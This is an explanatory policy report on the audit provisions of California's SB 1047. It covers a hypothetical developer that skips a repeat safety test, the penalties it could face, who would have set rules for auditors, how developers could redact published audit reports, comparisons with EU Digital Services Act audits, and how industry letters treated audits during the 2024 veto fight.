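Larkfield does not need to hire an auditor or get an auditor's approval before the release. It must send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of the release. The chief technology officer signs the statement without knowing that the February training should have led to a second test.

In June Larkfield hires an auditor, which satisfies the duty for 2026. The agency has not yet issued its rules, so the auditor relies on professional best practices. The auditor asks for the unredacted protocol, the test records and the log of training runs, and notices that the only biological test took place before the final training run. Larkfield permits interviews with staff, and the auditor learns from them that the head of safety asked for a repeat test and that a product manager refused because of the launch date.

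The auditor finishes the report in October. It must assess Larkfield's steps to comply, so the auditor describes the January test and Larkfield's commitment in the protocol to repeat it. It must also identify any noncompliance. The auditor records that Larkfield did not implement its protocol as written, which is a clear violation of section 22603, and recommends an immediate test. In the required assessment of internal controls, the auditor explains that the head of safety lacked the authority to delay a release. The lead auditor must sign the report. Larkfield publishes a redacted copy and sends that copy to the Attorney General, who may ask for the full report.

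The auditor also has to consider whether Larkfield failed to take reasonable care, which is less certain. The missed test and the decision to overrule the head of safety count against the company. But the January results were good, the extra training was brief, and the auditor does not know whether other developers repeat their tests after such small changes. Auditors might disagree about whether to report a second violation.

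The possible penalties depend on what happens next:

| What happens | Maximum percentage penalty for Larkfield | Other legal consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield repeats the test and the model is harmless | None | The Attorney General could still seek a ruling that Larkfield violated the law |
| Larkfield refuses to repeat the test, but there is no harm or imminent threat | None | The Attorney General could seek an order to run it, if a court accepts that the case meets the bar for an injunction |
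| The repeat test finds that the model gives dangerous help, and a court holds that the violation was an imminent threat to public safety | $15 million (10% of $150 million) | An order to restrict the model |
| Someone uses that help to injure people, and a court holds that the violation caused the injuries | $15 million for a first violation | Damages, and possibly punitive damages |
| Larkfield later commits another violation that causes harm, with the same model | $45 million (30% of $150 million) for the later violation | Damages, and possibly punitive damages |

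If the courts imposed both maximum penalties, the total would be $60 million, but the bill did not explain how to count violations. If Larkfield kept the model on the market for three months after the auditor's warning, the Attorney General might have called that a second violation, which could have added $45 million in penalties, while Larkfield would have called it a continuation of the first.

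The parties would also have disputed causation. Larkfield's lawyers might have shown that the biologists' test did not include the kind of question the attacker had asked. In that case, the company would still have violated its protocol, but repeating the test would not have prevented the injuries, so a court might have rejected the percentage penalty for that violation. The Attorney General would then have needed to show that Larkfield lacked reasonable care in some other way, perhaps by using such a narrow test.

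The auditor's report would have been important evidence in that lawsuit because it would have shown that Larkfield knew about the missing test from October onwards. If the injuries came later, that could have strengthened a claim for punitive damages. Larkfield might therefore have wanted a milder report. An auditor who agreed to leave the missing test out of the report and certified that the company had followed its protocol would have made a knowing misrepresentation. The intended maximum penalty for a first offence was $50,000, possibly less than the fee for the next year's audit.

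## Who would have set the rules for auditors

Larkfield's auditor had to rely on professional best practices because the state's rules for audits were not due until 1 January 2027. SB 1047 assigned writing them to the Government Operations Agency, in a new section 11547.6 of the Government Code. The agency oversees the state government's internal operations, including purchasing, personnel and technology. It had done some work related to AI, because its secretary was responsible for a plan on how state departments could tell where digital content came from, but regulating audits of private companies would have been a very different task.

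Under the text that the California Legislature passed, the agency had to:

- take account of existing standards, whether from federal or state law, industry self-regulation or standards bodies, and of input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community;
- issue "binding auditing requirements" to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the auditing process;
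- keep those requirements consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, and from the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST;
- obtain the approval of the Board of Frontier Models before the rules took effect.

The agency would then have had to issue regulations every year. Under the July draft, the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed its guidance only every two years. Yearly rules could have kept up with a fast-moving industry, though developers and auditors might have had to adjust their procedures every year. The agency could presumably have reissued the same text with small changes.

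The list of people to consult did not mention auditors or consumer groups. This probably would not have mattered much, because the bill did not exempt the agency from California's ordinary rulemaking procedure, which requires an agency to publish its proposal and accept public comments for at least 45 days.

Besides the rules on how to audit a developer, the agency had to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, on the same timetable and with the same board approval. This guidance could have described what a careful developer does, which might have helped auditors apply the vague duty of reasonable care. But developers only had to "consider" the guidance, so an auditor could not have treated every departure from it as a violation.

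### The Board of Frontier Models

The board had five seats in the July draft and nine in the enrolled bill. Calvin said the larger board would bring in more expertise on weapons of mass destruction, infrastructure security and AI safety.

| Seats | Required background | Appointing authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
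| 1 | Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | None specified | Senate Rules Committee |

Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, described the board as a group of "AI and safety experts." That would probably have been true of most members, but the Senate Rules Committee could have appointed anyone who met the conflict-of-interest rules. None of the nine seats required auditing experience. The board would have been well qualified to judge whether audits covered the right dangers, but less qualified to judge how many records an auditor should sample.

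Calvin wrote that the board would oversee the agency's work on the bill, but the only power the bill expressly gave the board was to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. The bill did not authorise the board to write rules itself, approve individual auditors or read their unredacted reports. The board could have withheld approval of a draft it disliked until the agency changed it.

The governor would have had a lot of influence over both bodies. The governor already appoints the agency's secretary. Under the bill, the governor would also have appointed five of the nine board members and could have appointed the board's executive officer. The bill set no voting rule for the board. If the board decided by simple majority, the governor's five appointees could have approved the audit rules without votes from the legislature's four appointees.

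Members served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, so a governor could have removed an appointee over a vote the governor disliked. This fits badly with another clause requiring members to be free of outside influence and not to take instructions from anyone. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, a critique of the July draft, had objected to a politically controlled agency with "unilateral power to set standards" and no term limits. The final bill limited members to eight consecutive years but left the political control largely in place.

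The 19 August version of the bill gave the board nine seats. The 22 August version, shown in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), added the ban on financial interests, the eight-year limit and the requirement that the Speaker appoint academics.

The ban covered any financial interest in "an entity that is subject to regulation by the board", at appointment and during the member's term. Strictly speaking, the board did not regulate anyone, since the agency issued the rules. A court would probably still have applied the ban to developers of covered models, because otherwise the ban would have had no effect. The court might also have applied it to audit firms, since the audit rules would have bound them directly.

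On that reading, the industry member could not have been a current employee of a company training covered models, or a former employee who still held its shares. The governor would have had to appoint someone from another kind of company, perhaps a start-up with smaller models. The bill set no minimum amount for a financial interest, so it was unclear whether a retirement fund containing a few Microsoft or Alphabet shares would have disqualified someone. The bill also did not stop a member from joining a regulated company immediately after leaving the board.

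### Who would have paid

The bill set aside no money for the agency or the board. The July draft would have allowed the Frontier Model Division to charge developers a fee for filing their certifications, up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The August amendments removed the fee along with the Division. Penalties would not have funded the agency or the board either, because they would have gone into a fund for enforcement by the Attorney General.

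The agency would have had to write the audit rules despite the lack of money. SB 1047 made CalCompute, its proposed public computing cluster, conditional on funding in a later budget, but it attached no such condition to the audit rules or the board.

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's fiscal adviser, estimated that a proposed commission to regulate certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would cover most of that. The estimate is only a very rough guide to the cost of SB 1047's board, which would have had a much narrower job and probably cost far less.

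### The first year without rules

The audit requirement would almost certainly have started before there were any rules for auditors. It would have begun on 1 January 2026, a year before the agency's deadline for the rules. The agency could have started drafting in 2025 and finished early, but the rules could not take effect without the approval of the board, whose members would not have taken their seats until the day the requirement began.

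The gap could also have lasted more than a year, because the bill set a deadline for the agency but none for the board's decision. If the two had disagreed, for example over how strict the independence rules should be, the 2027 audits might also have gone ahead without rules. The drafters had planned for delay in setting new computing thresholds: if the agency missed that deadline, the old thresholds stayed in force. The only fallback for audits was the phrase "best practices for auditors."

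That phrase made more sense in the July draft, shown in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, because the Frontier Model Division would have explained it in guidance. In August the drafters removed the guidance but kept the phrase, and the enrolled bill did not define it.

An auditor in 2026 could have used any of several general standards to plan the work and choose a sample of documents. The federal government publishes auditing standards for public programmes, accountants have standards for checking a company's claims about its own controls, and the International Organization for Standardization publishes guidelines for auditing management systems. These broadly agree that auditors should avoid conflicts of interest, collect enough evidence to support their findings and keep proper records.

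They would have been less helpful on questions specific to AI. Suppose Larkfield's records showed that its model had passed a biological-weapons test. One auditor might have accepted the biologists' signed report, another might have asked an independent specialist to check the test questions, and a third might have insisted on rerunning the test. Each could have claimed to follow best practices, and the public would have seen three reports of the same kind based on very different amounts of checking.

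It is also unclear who would have been at fault for a careless audit in 2026. The bill required the developer to hire an auditor who followed best practices. The auditor had to follow the agency's regulations, but none would have existed yet. A careless but honest auditor might therefore not have violated anything, as long as the report contained the required parts. The developer might have been in violation for hiring that auditor, but it would have faced no percentage penalty unless there was harm or an imminent threat.

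The change to the new rules could also have caused confusion. A developer could have met its duty for 2026 by hiring an auditor that December, even if nearly all the work took place in 2027. The bill did not specify whether the new rules would have applied to an audit already under way, so the agency would have had to settle this in the regulations.

Starting audits before the rules were finished would have let the agency learn from problems in the first audits instead of guessing at them. An uneven outside check may also be better than a year with none. But the August amendments could have achieved most of these benefits by requiring interim guidance or moving the first audits to the middle of 2027.

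### What the rules could have required

The enrolled bill did not require auditors to have a licence, pass a test or show any particular experience. Its list of definitions did not include "auditor", "third party" or "independent." The agency could have filled many of these gaps, because the bill told it to ensure the independence and effectiveness of the process. Among the matters it would have had to consider were:

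- **Other business.** An audit firm that also sells a developer security advice may not want to report that the developer's security is poor. Federal law bars auditors of public companies from providing certain other services to those clients, such as bookkeeping, and the agency could have copied that approach.
- **Long relationships.** The bill allowed a developer to use the same auditor every year. For public companies, federal rules require the lead audit partner to step aside after five years.
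- **Shares and past employment.** Nothing in the bill prevented a former head of safety from auditing the work of their old team, or an auditor from owning shares in the client.
- **Payment.** The developer would have chosen and paid its auditor. The agency might have banned fees that depended on the findings, but it would have been harder to justify taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, since the bill required the developer to "retain" one.
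- **Access to the model.** The rules could have settled whether auditors were entitled to question the model and interview staff, which the bill left unclear.

The agency's aims could also have conflicted, and the bill did not rank them. Cheap, quick audits that rely on the company's own records would serve "efficiency", while "effectiveness" may require slower audits in which the auditor repeats some of the tests.

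It is doubtful that the agency could have gone further and licensed auditors. The bill authorised requirements "applicable to audits", which is not quite the same as deciding who may conduct them. The legislature had also dropped accreditation from the bill in July, and California courts often treat such a deletion as evidence that legislators did not want what they removed. However, Calvin described the new rules as "binding regulations for auditors", and it is hard to ensure an effective audit without considering whether the auditor knows about AI. A rule requiring relevant experience would probably have survived a legal challenge, while a full licensing system might not have. A year later, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described a separate bill to enrol AI auditors with the same agency.

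### The wrong subdivision

Section 22603(e)(2) cited subdivision (d) of section 11547.6, which covered computing thresholds, instead of the audit rules in subdivision (e). Read literally, it required auditors to follow regulations unrelated to conducting audits.

The mistake dates from 19 August, when the audit rules first appeared in the bill. Subdivision (d) already dealt with computing thresholds in that version, so later reordering did not cause the error.

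A developer or auditor who disliked the rules might have used this mistake to argue that they were not binding. The argument would probably have failed, for several reasons:

- Subdivision (e) was enough by itself. It called the rules "binding" and applied them to audits under section 22603(e), so they did not depend on the faulty reference.
- The penalty clause for auditors covered violations of regulations under section 11547.6 as a whole, without naming a subdivision.
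- The literal reading would have left section 22603(e)(2) with almost no purpose.
- The bill's request for a liberal interpretation favours the sensible reading here too.

California courts sometimes correct plain drafting errors. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the state's Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in the legal test for insanity because it concluded the drafters had made a mistake. The correction needed here was smaller and more obvious. An auditor facing a fine could still have argued that a law should give clear notice of what it punishes, but the penalty clause makes that argument weak.

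The agency would probably have dealt with the problem sooner than a court. California's rulemaking procedure requires an agency to identify the law that authorises each regulation, so the agency could have cited subdivision (e).

### The federal guidance

The requirement that the audit rules be consistent with federal guidance would have done little to set a minimum standard unless that guidance dealt with audits. A rule on how often to change auditors, for example, cannot conflict with guidance that doesn't discuss the subject.

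NIST's best-known document on the subject, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It recommends regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. It allows an internal review where SB 1047 required an outside one, and it does not explain how to conduct either. In July 2024 the AI Safety Institute published a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which it revised in January 2025. This was closer to the bill's concerns because it advised developers on measuring and reducing the risk that people would use their models to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. An auditor could have compared a developer's testing with that advice, but the draft was written for developers and was not a manual for checking their compliance with a law.

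Federal guidance would therefore have helped with what a developer should do about dangerous capabilities, but it would not have been enough to settle the agency's main questions, such as how independent an auditor must be, how much evidence to collect and when to rerun a test.

In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name would probably not have affected the clause. Courts usually treat a renamed body as the same one if it continues the same kind of work, and the centre remained part of NIST, which the bill named separately.

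The policy change that came with the new name could have mattered more. The department presented the centre as a partner for industry and emphasised voluntary agreements and innovation. If the centre had then published guidance advising against mandatory outside audits, or recommending that auditors see only summaries of test results, the words "at a minimum" suggest that California could still have asked for more. But a developer could have used the clause, which was probably meant to stop California from setting weak rules, to argue that a stricter state rule was not "consistent" with the federal advice. The agency would have faced that argument again with each year's regulations.

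## What the public would have seen of an audit report

The public would have seen a redacted copy of each SB 1047 audit report, and the developer would have decided what to redact. The full report would have stayed private, although the Attorney General could have asked to read it.

The bill that the California Legislature passed required the developer to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy of the audit report and send the same copy to the Attorney General. The Attorney General could see the full report only "upon request", so someone in that office would have had to decide that a report deserved a closer look. The request could have come long after the audit, because the developer had to keep the full version for as long as the model was available plus five years. The Government Operations Agency had no equivalent right, so it would have had to use the public redacted copies if it wanted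 to learn from the first audits before writing its rules.

The bill set no deadline for publishing the audit report, although section 22603 gave a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident and 30 days to publish a materially changed protocol. Larkfield, the invented company whose auditor finished in October, could have published the report the next day or tried to hold it back until spring. A court would probably have required publication within a reasonable time, and the agency might have set a limit in its audit rules. The bill also didn't specify how long the redacted copy had to stay online.

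### What a developer could have cut

A developer could redact something only if this was "reasonably necessary" to protect one of three things:

- **Public safety.** This would have covered a description of an unrepaired security hole, or test results that would help someone build a weapon.
- **Trade secrets.** The bill used the ordinary definition in California's Civil Code. Roughly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret.
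- **Confidential information under state and federal law.** Examples might include employees' personal data or classified material from a government contract. A confidentiality clause in the auditor's contract would probably not have been enough, or a developer could have made the whole report confidential by agreement.

The bill's permitted reasons for redaction did not include embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit. The word "necessary" also suggests that a developer should have removed only the sensitive details from a page.

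But the developer applied these tests itself. The bill named nobody to review the redactions and did not require the developer to explain or mark them, although a "redacted copy" would normally have visible gaps.

The Attorney General could have compared the two versions, but would not have been required to. An unjustified redaction would have violated section 22603, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the developer to publish a fuller version. As with a skipped audit, a percentage penalty would have been unlikely.

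The next year's auditor or an employee might also have noticed an improper redaction. The auditor had to check compliance with the publication rules too, and could have reported that the previous year's redactions went too far. An employee who saw the company hiding a finding could have told the Attorney General under the bill's whistleblower protections.

### The missing test at Larkfield

Larkfield's auditor found that the company had skipped a repeat of its biological-weapons test. The full report would have contained much more than that one fact, and the grounds for redaction would have applied differently to each part:

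| Part of the finding | Could Larkfield have cut it? |
|---|---|
| The protocol required a second test, and Larkfield released the model without one | Probably not |
| The questions in the January test and the model's answers | Yes, for public safety, if they would help someone make a weapon |
| The method that improved the model's scientific answers in February | Yes, if it was a trade secret |
| The head of safety asked for a second test, and a product manager refused because of the launch date | Perhaps the names, if privacy law protected them, but probably not the refusal |
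| The auditor's recommendation to run the test immediately | Probably not |

Larkfield's best argument for hiding the fact that the test was missing would have been public safety. If people learned that nobody had tested the updated model for help with biological weapons, some might have tried to use it for that purpose. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the few weeks it might take to repeat the test. But Larkfield could have withdrawn the updated model during those weeks, so it is hard to call the redaction "necessary."

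Larkfield might also have claimed that its failure was a trade secret, because competitors could use the news to win customers. A court would probably have had little sympathy for this claim, because the value of a trade secret normally comes from knowing how to do something, and Larkfield would have been trying to protect the fact that it had failed to do something.

A developer willing to stretch the rules could still have obscured a violation with a few redactions. If the public copy stated only that Larkfield "did not complete" something "before" something else, with the rest redacted, the violation could have been a late form or a missing weapons test. The report did not need to give an overall verdict, so the reader might have had no other way to judge how serious the violation was.

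### The public records exemption

The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask a state agency for its records. Without an exemption, a journalist could have requested any full audit report the Attorney General had obtained, and might have seen what the developer had redacted from the public version. SB 1047 therefore exempted from the act every auditor's report that a developer disclosed to the Attorney General under the audit provision.

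California's constitution requires the legislature to justify a law that limits public access to official records. Legislators justified the bill's limits in section 8 by saying that full reports might contain "corporate proprietary information" or information about models that "could threaten public safety if disclosed to the public."

These are good reasons for withholding parts of a report, but the exemption covered all of it. If Larkfield had wrongly cut a harmless sentence, nobody could have used the Public Records Act to force its release.

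The Attorney General might have been able to release the report voluntarily, because exemptions from the act generally permit an agency to withhold a record without forbidding disclosure. Trade secret law and other confidentiality rules would still have applied. The bill expressly allowed the Attorney General to publish a whistleblower's complaint, or a summary of one, after removing confidential or dangerous details, if publication would serve the public interest, but it had no similar clause for audit reports.

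Findings could also have come out in a lawsuit. The exemption applied to records requests, not evidence in court, although a judge could have sealed the sensitive parts.

### Letting the company edit its own audit

Some secrecy was unavoidable because an auditor would have had to report any weakness it found in a developer's cybersecurity, and publishing the details before the developer fixed it would have helped attackers. A developer that expected its training methods to become public would also have had a reason to show its auditor as little as possible.

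There was a case for letting the developer redact the audit report. The developer would have known which details were sensitive, and a state reviewer would have needed technical staff, which the bill did not fund.

An obvious objection is that developers would have chosen which criticisms of themselves the public could read. Evidence from Europe gives some reason to worry. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the first 19 published audits of large online platforms and search engines under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Zornetta argues that when nobody can verify a company's disclosures, the company keeps complete control over what becomes public. The auditors found material inaccuracies in nearly all the companies' transparency disclosures, which the law required and the companies knew would be audited. This is evidence of poor reporting, not excessive redaction,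 but it suggests that a legal duty to disclose and the prospect of an audit do not ensure that companies disclose well.

The Attorney General's access to the full report would have partly answered the objection, because a company could not have been sure that its cuts would go unnoticed. But the public would not have known whether anyone had compared the published version with the full one. The drafters could have required developers to give the Attorney General a written reason for each cut, which would have cost the state very little.

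### Redacted audits in Europe

The Digital Services Act has such a requirement. As under SB 1047, the company edits the public copy. It may remove confidential information or anything that would endanger security, the public or its users. But it must send the full report to regulators without waiting for a request, and it must publish its version within three months of receiving the audit. In its guidance, the European Commission tells companies to justify every cut to the regulators and to make cuts visible, for example by blacking out text. The Commission may treat unjustified cuts as a violation of the law. The Commission's test for confidentiality also weighs the harm to the company against the public's interest in publication, which SB 1047's trade secret ground for cuts did not.

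One published audit shows that redaction can be fairly harmless. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the consultancy FTI Consulting audited the social network, formerly called Twitter. The public copy redacts the names of the audit team and X's head of compliance, but leaves plenty of criticism in its summary of findings. For example, FTI found that X seemed to treat accounts with large followings differently from regular users' accounts. It also could not get enough evidence to decide whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively.

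FTI declined to attach documents proving its qualifications to its report because of "the potential for unlimited distribution" and offered to share them confidentially on written request. If an SB 1047 auditor had been equally cautious about its findings, even the version that the Attorney General could read would have lacked some details.

The companies' own risk assessments, which they publish with the audits, show more clearly how much companies withhold. Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, found that TikTok and X had blacked out blocks of text, while most of the others seemed to have published their assessments in full. One explanation Albert mentions for this openness is that the assessments were too vague to contain anything worth hiding. It was unclear whether the companies had made further cuts without marking them. Most of the assessments covered a period that had ended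 more than a year earlier.

Outsiders have found it hard to challenge these cuts. In September 2023 a journalist asked the European Commission for X's first risk assessment, and the Commission refused. X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed, and the journalist objected that "key parts" were missing. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, issued a *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to review the document individually, including the redacted passages, and to explain anything it still withheld. The Ombudsman presumed that the Commission had already checked X's cuts but could not review that check because the Commission had not shared it.

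The Ombudsman also rejected the idea that such a document could be commercially sensitive throughout. A Californian journalist could have made the same objection to SB 1047's exemption for whole audit reports, but would have had a weaker case because the exemption would have been written into the law.

Negative conclusions have nevertheless reached the European public. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted negative overall opinions in 19 of the 23 reports it examined. This count makes the results look worse than they were, because one negative conclusion on any obligation is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. Only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative. KPMG conducts some of these audits, so it has an interest in how they look, but anyone can check its count against the published reports.

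The published DSA audits also contained useful facts about how companies interpret vague legal duties. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. A published SB 1047 audit could have shown similar details, such as how much extra training a developer allowed before it repeated a safety test.

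Holznagel was more troubled that Ernst & Young gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations. Ernst & Young said the Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that the auditor had not seen. Holznagel argues that the law lets a company cut sensitive information from the public copy but does not let an auditor skip the work.

FTI's audit of X gave conclusions on obligations under investigation, and some were negative. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X rejected the recommendations on managing risks and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave no conclusion on ten obligations under investigation, including those on which FTI's conclusions had been negative. The new report therefore contained no criticism on those points for X to redact. SB 1047 would also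 have let a developer change auditors every year, and its limits on redaction would not have prevented this kind of omission.

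## August and September 2024: audits in the fight over the veto

Audits were a minor subject in the campaign over SB 1047. Of eight prominent letters that companies, business groups and members of Congress sent between 23 July and 23 August 2024, only two mention the audit provision, and neither makes it the main complaint. Most of the argument was about liability, the size thresholds and openly published models. Newsom's veto message does not mention audits.

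### What the letters said about audits

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote about the bill both before and after the August amendments. In July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state penalise a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its own staff had found the company's safety policy ambiguous in many places when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted developers to decide what their safety plans contained and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

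The bill already required a yearly audit, but Anthropic did not mention it. The company asked for three whole sections to be deleted, none of which contained the audit requirement. It also accepted that the state should be able to act against a developer that failed to implement its own plan or made false statements about it. A compliance auditor could have found both kinds of violation, so Anthropic's proposals were at least compatible with an audit.

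On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. This time audits came first on its list of remaining concerns. Anthropic worried about how the Government Operations Agency's optional guidance on safety plans would interact with the agency's binding rules for auditors and the auditors' own judgements of reasonable care.

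It did not explain how this could go wrong, but one possibility starts with the agency recommending a certain test in its guidance. The agency's rules also require auditors to look closely at any developer that has not followed the guidance. A developer skips the test because it has a better one, and the auditor reports a lack of reasonable care. The Attorney General then uses the report to ask a court for an injunction. After that, few developers would want to skip the test, even though it is officially optional.

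Anthropic thought the audit rules would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement, and it noted that developers did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations. It said that good implementation could produce clear standards for auditors, while bad implementation could draw audits away from "the core safety aspects of the bill." Elsewhere in the letter, it listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable and complained that the public and lawmakers could not verify whether companies followed their safety plans. Anthropic was therefore worried about how much the state would control outside audits, not about the audits themselves.

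The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that backed the bill, pointed in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) to the bill's limits on civil penalties, under which a bad audit report could not have led to a fine by itself. But the institute also said that a court could order a developer to fix a serious vulnerability before selling the model any further, which could cost a company with a popular product more than a fine.

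The other letter that discusses audits came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. Its chief legal officer sent the fourteen-page letter to Wiener on 2 August, before the amendments. The letter covers audits in only a few sentences, in a section on civil liability. It argues that audits would be a heavy burden for start-ups, that there were no standard measures of AI safety for auditors to use, and that audit reports would expose confidential information.

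The remaining letters dealt with other matters. OpenAI (2024) argued for federal regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was not ready for such a law (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). After the amendments, she and a colleague, Anna Eshoo, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly. They still opposed the bill but praised its new public reporting requirements (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They did not list these requirements, but the amendments had added a duty to publish a redacted audit report, so they may have been praising part of the audit provision.

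The omission of audits is most surprising in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which the Chamber and its allies issued on 23 August, urging Assembly members to vote no. By then the audit rules had become binding and were due to start two years earlier than first planned. The alert criticizes in some detail the duties of computing cluster operators, the shutdown requirement and the definition of critical harm. It objects to "high compliance costs" in general but does not mention auditors.

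| Letter | Position on the bill | Comments on audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 23 July | Would support it if amended | None |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Opposed | Too burdensome for start-ups; no standard measures; risk to confidential information |
| Lofgren, 7 August | Opposed | None |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Opposed | None by name; praise for new public reporting |
| OpenAI, 21 August | Opposed | None |
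| Anthropic, 21 August | Benefits probably greater than costs | Unclear how the state's rules for auditors would interact with its guidance |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | Opposed | None |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 23 August | Opposed | None |

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, both expressed concerns, and Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. The report's summary of the letters is too brief to show what either company thought about audits.

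### Cost

None of the eight letters estimated the price of an audit. Andreessen Horowitz argued that requirements which look simple to a large company are "substantial and burdensome" for a start-up. The strength of this objection depends mostly on whether start-ups would have needed audits.

The firm argued that they would, because even young AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it said that many had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay its staff and will probably train several models.

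Andreessen Horowitz also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, but it did not identify any above the higher threshold for training from scratch. Its stronger point was that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The enrolled bill added one.

Wiener answered that the bill did not apply to start-ups. In a letter to Lofgren on 11 August, which the campaign website SafeSecureAI (2024) posted, he wrote that the $100 million threshold "excludes the vast majority of AI developers." Writing for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, Gandhi made a similar argument in *Setting the Record Straight*. He described the estimated cost of compliance as relatively low and wrote that the developers affected would be "billion- and trillion-dollar companies." Neither discussed the cost of audits separately.

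Simple arithmetic supports them. A $500,000 audit would add 0.5% to the computing cost of the cheapest covered model, and three yearly audits would add 1.5%. The developer's staff would also have to spend time finding records and answering questions, and a thorough audit that repeated some of the safety tests could cost several times as much. Even at $5 million a year, the audit would have been a modest expense for a company that could afford to train such a model.

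The best evidence on this point comes from Anthropic, which expected to have to pay for these audits. It told Newsom that the amended bill would probably be "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours." It was assessing the whole bill, including the audits. Anthropic had a reputation for caring about safety and may have been more willing than its competitors to bear the cost. But it had openly criticized other parts of the bill, so it would presumably have objected to the price of an audit if that had worried it.

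The bill's narrow scope kept costs away from start-ups, but Lofgren and Eshoo warned that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulatory process to protect their power. They did not apply this warning to auditors, but it fits them well, because an audit firm with only five possible clients has a strong financial reason not to offend them.

### Exposure of secrets

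Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill did not protect the confidential and possibly privileged information in audit reports. It feared that competitors or criminals could obtain advanced technology "through a simple California Public Records Act request."

The concern about trade secrets was reasonable, because under the July draft developers would have sent their full audit reports to a state office. It was probably overstated, since California law already allowed agencies to withhold some trade secrets from people who requested public records. But a developer would have had to rely on the state to recognise what was secret and to defend the decision to withhold it if someone challenged that in court.

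The August amendments addressed most of this by letting developers redact the copy they sent to the state and exempting audit reports from the Public Records Act. Neither Wiener's letter to Lofgren nor Gandhi's reply discusses the secrecy of audit reports, so the amended text is the clearest answer the bill's supporters gave.

The amendments did not remove the risk that a developer's secrets would leak through its auditor. To check a developer's cybersecurity, an auditor might have needed a list of weaknesses in it, which a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. A small audit firm would probably have been easier to break into than Google. The audit clause did not require auditors to protect the material they received, although the agency could have required this in its rules and developers could have insisted on it in their contracts. Auditors could also have avoided taking copies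 of the most sensitive documents by reading them on the developer's premises.

### Missing standards

In her letter, Lofgren made the fullest argument that the technical groundwork was missing. She wrote that the "standards, benchmarks, and evaluations" needed to carry out the bill were significantly underdeveloped, and claimed that the bill would make companies follow guidance that did not yet exist from NIST, the federal standards body. Andreessen Horowitz similarly argued that without standard measures of AI safety, both auditors and the companies they audited would struggle.

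Wiener replied that NIST had recently published a detailed draft on managing the risks of such models. He also argued that the safety commitments large developers made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 showed that they already knew how to test for these dangers. He added that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. Gandhi pointed out that the bill would not have required developers to follow NIST's guidance. They would only have had to consider it.

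These replies are more convincing for model evaluations than for compliance audits, because NIST had written its draft for developers, not auditors. The audit rules were also an exception to Gandhi's point. They had to be consistent with federal guidance, so the state of that guidance mattered more for the audit than for most of the bill.

The lack of standards would have caused the most trouble over the duty of reasonable care, which Anthropic singled out in August as a source of ambiguity in audits. People also disagreed about whether anyone in 2024 was qualified to make such judgements.

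Anthropic and Lofgren agreed that the science was immature. Lofgren therefore asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. But Anthropic thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away, too soon to wait for settled standards, and suggested flexible regulation in the meantime.

### State or federal control

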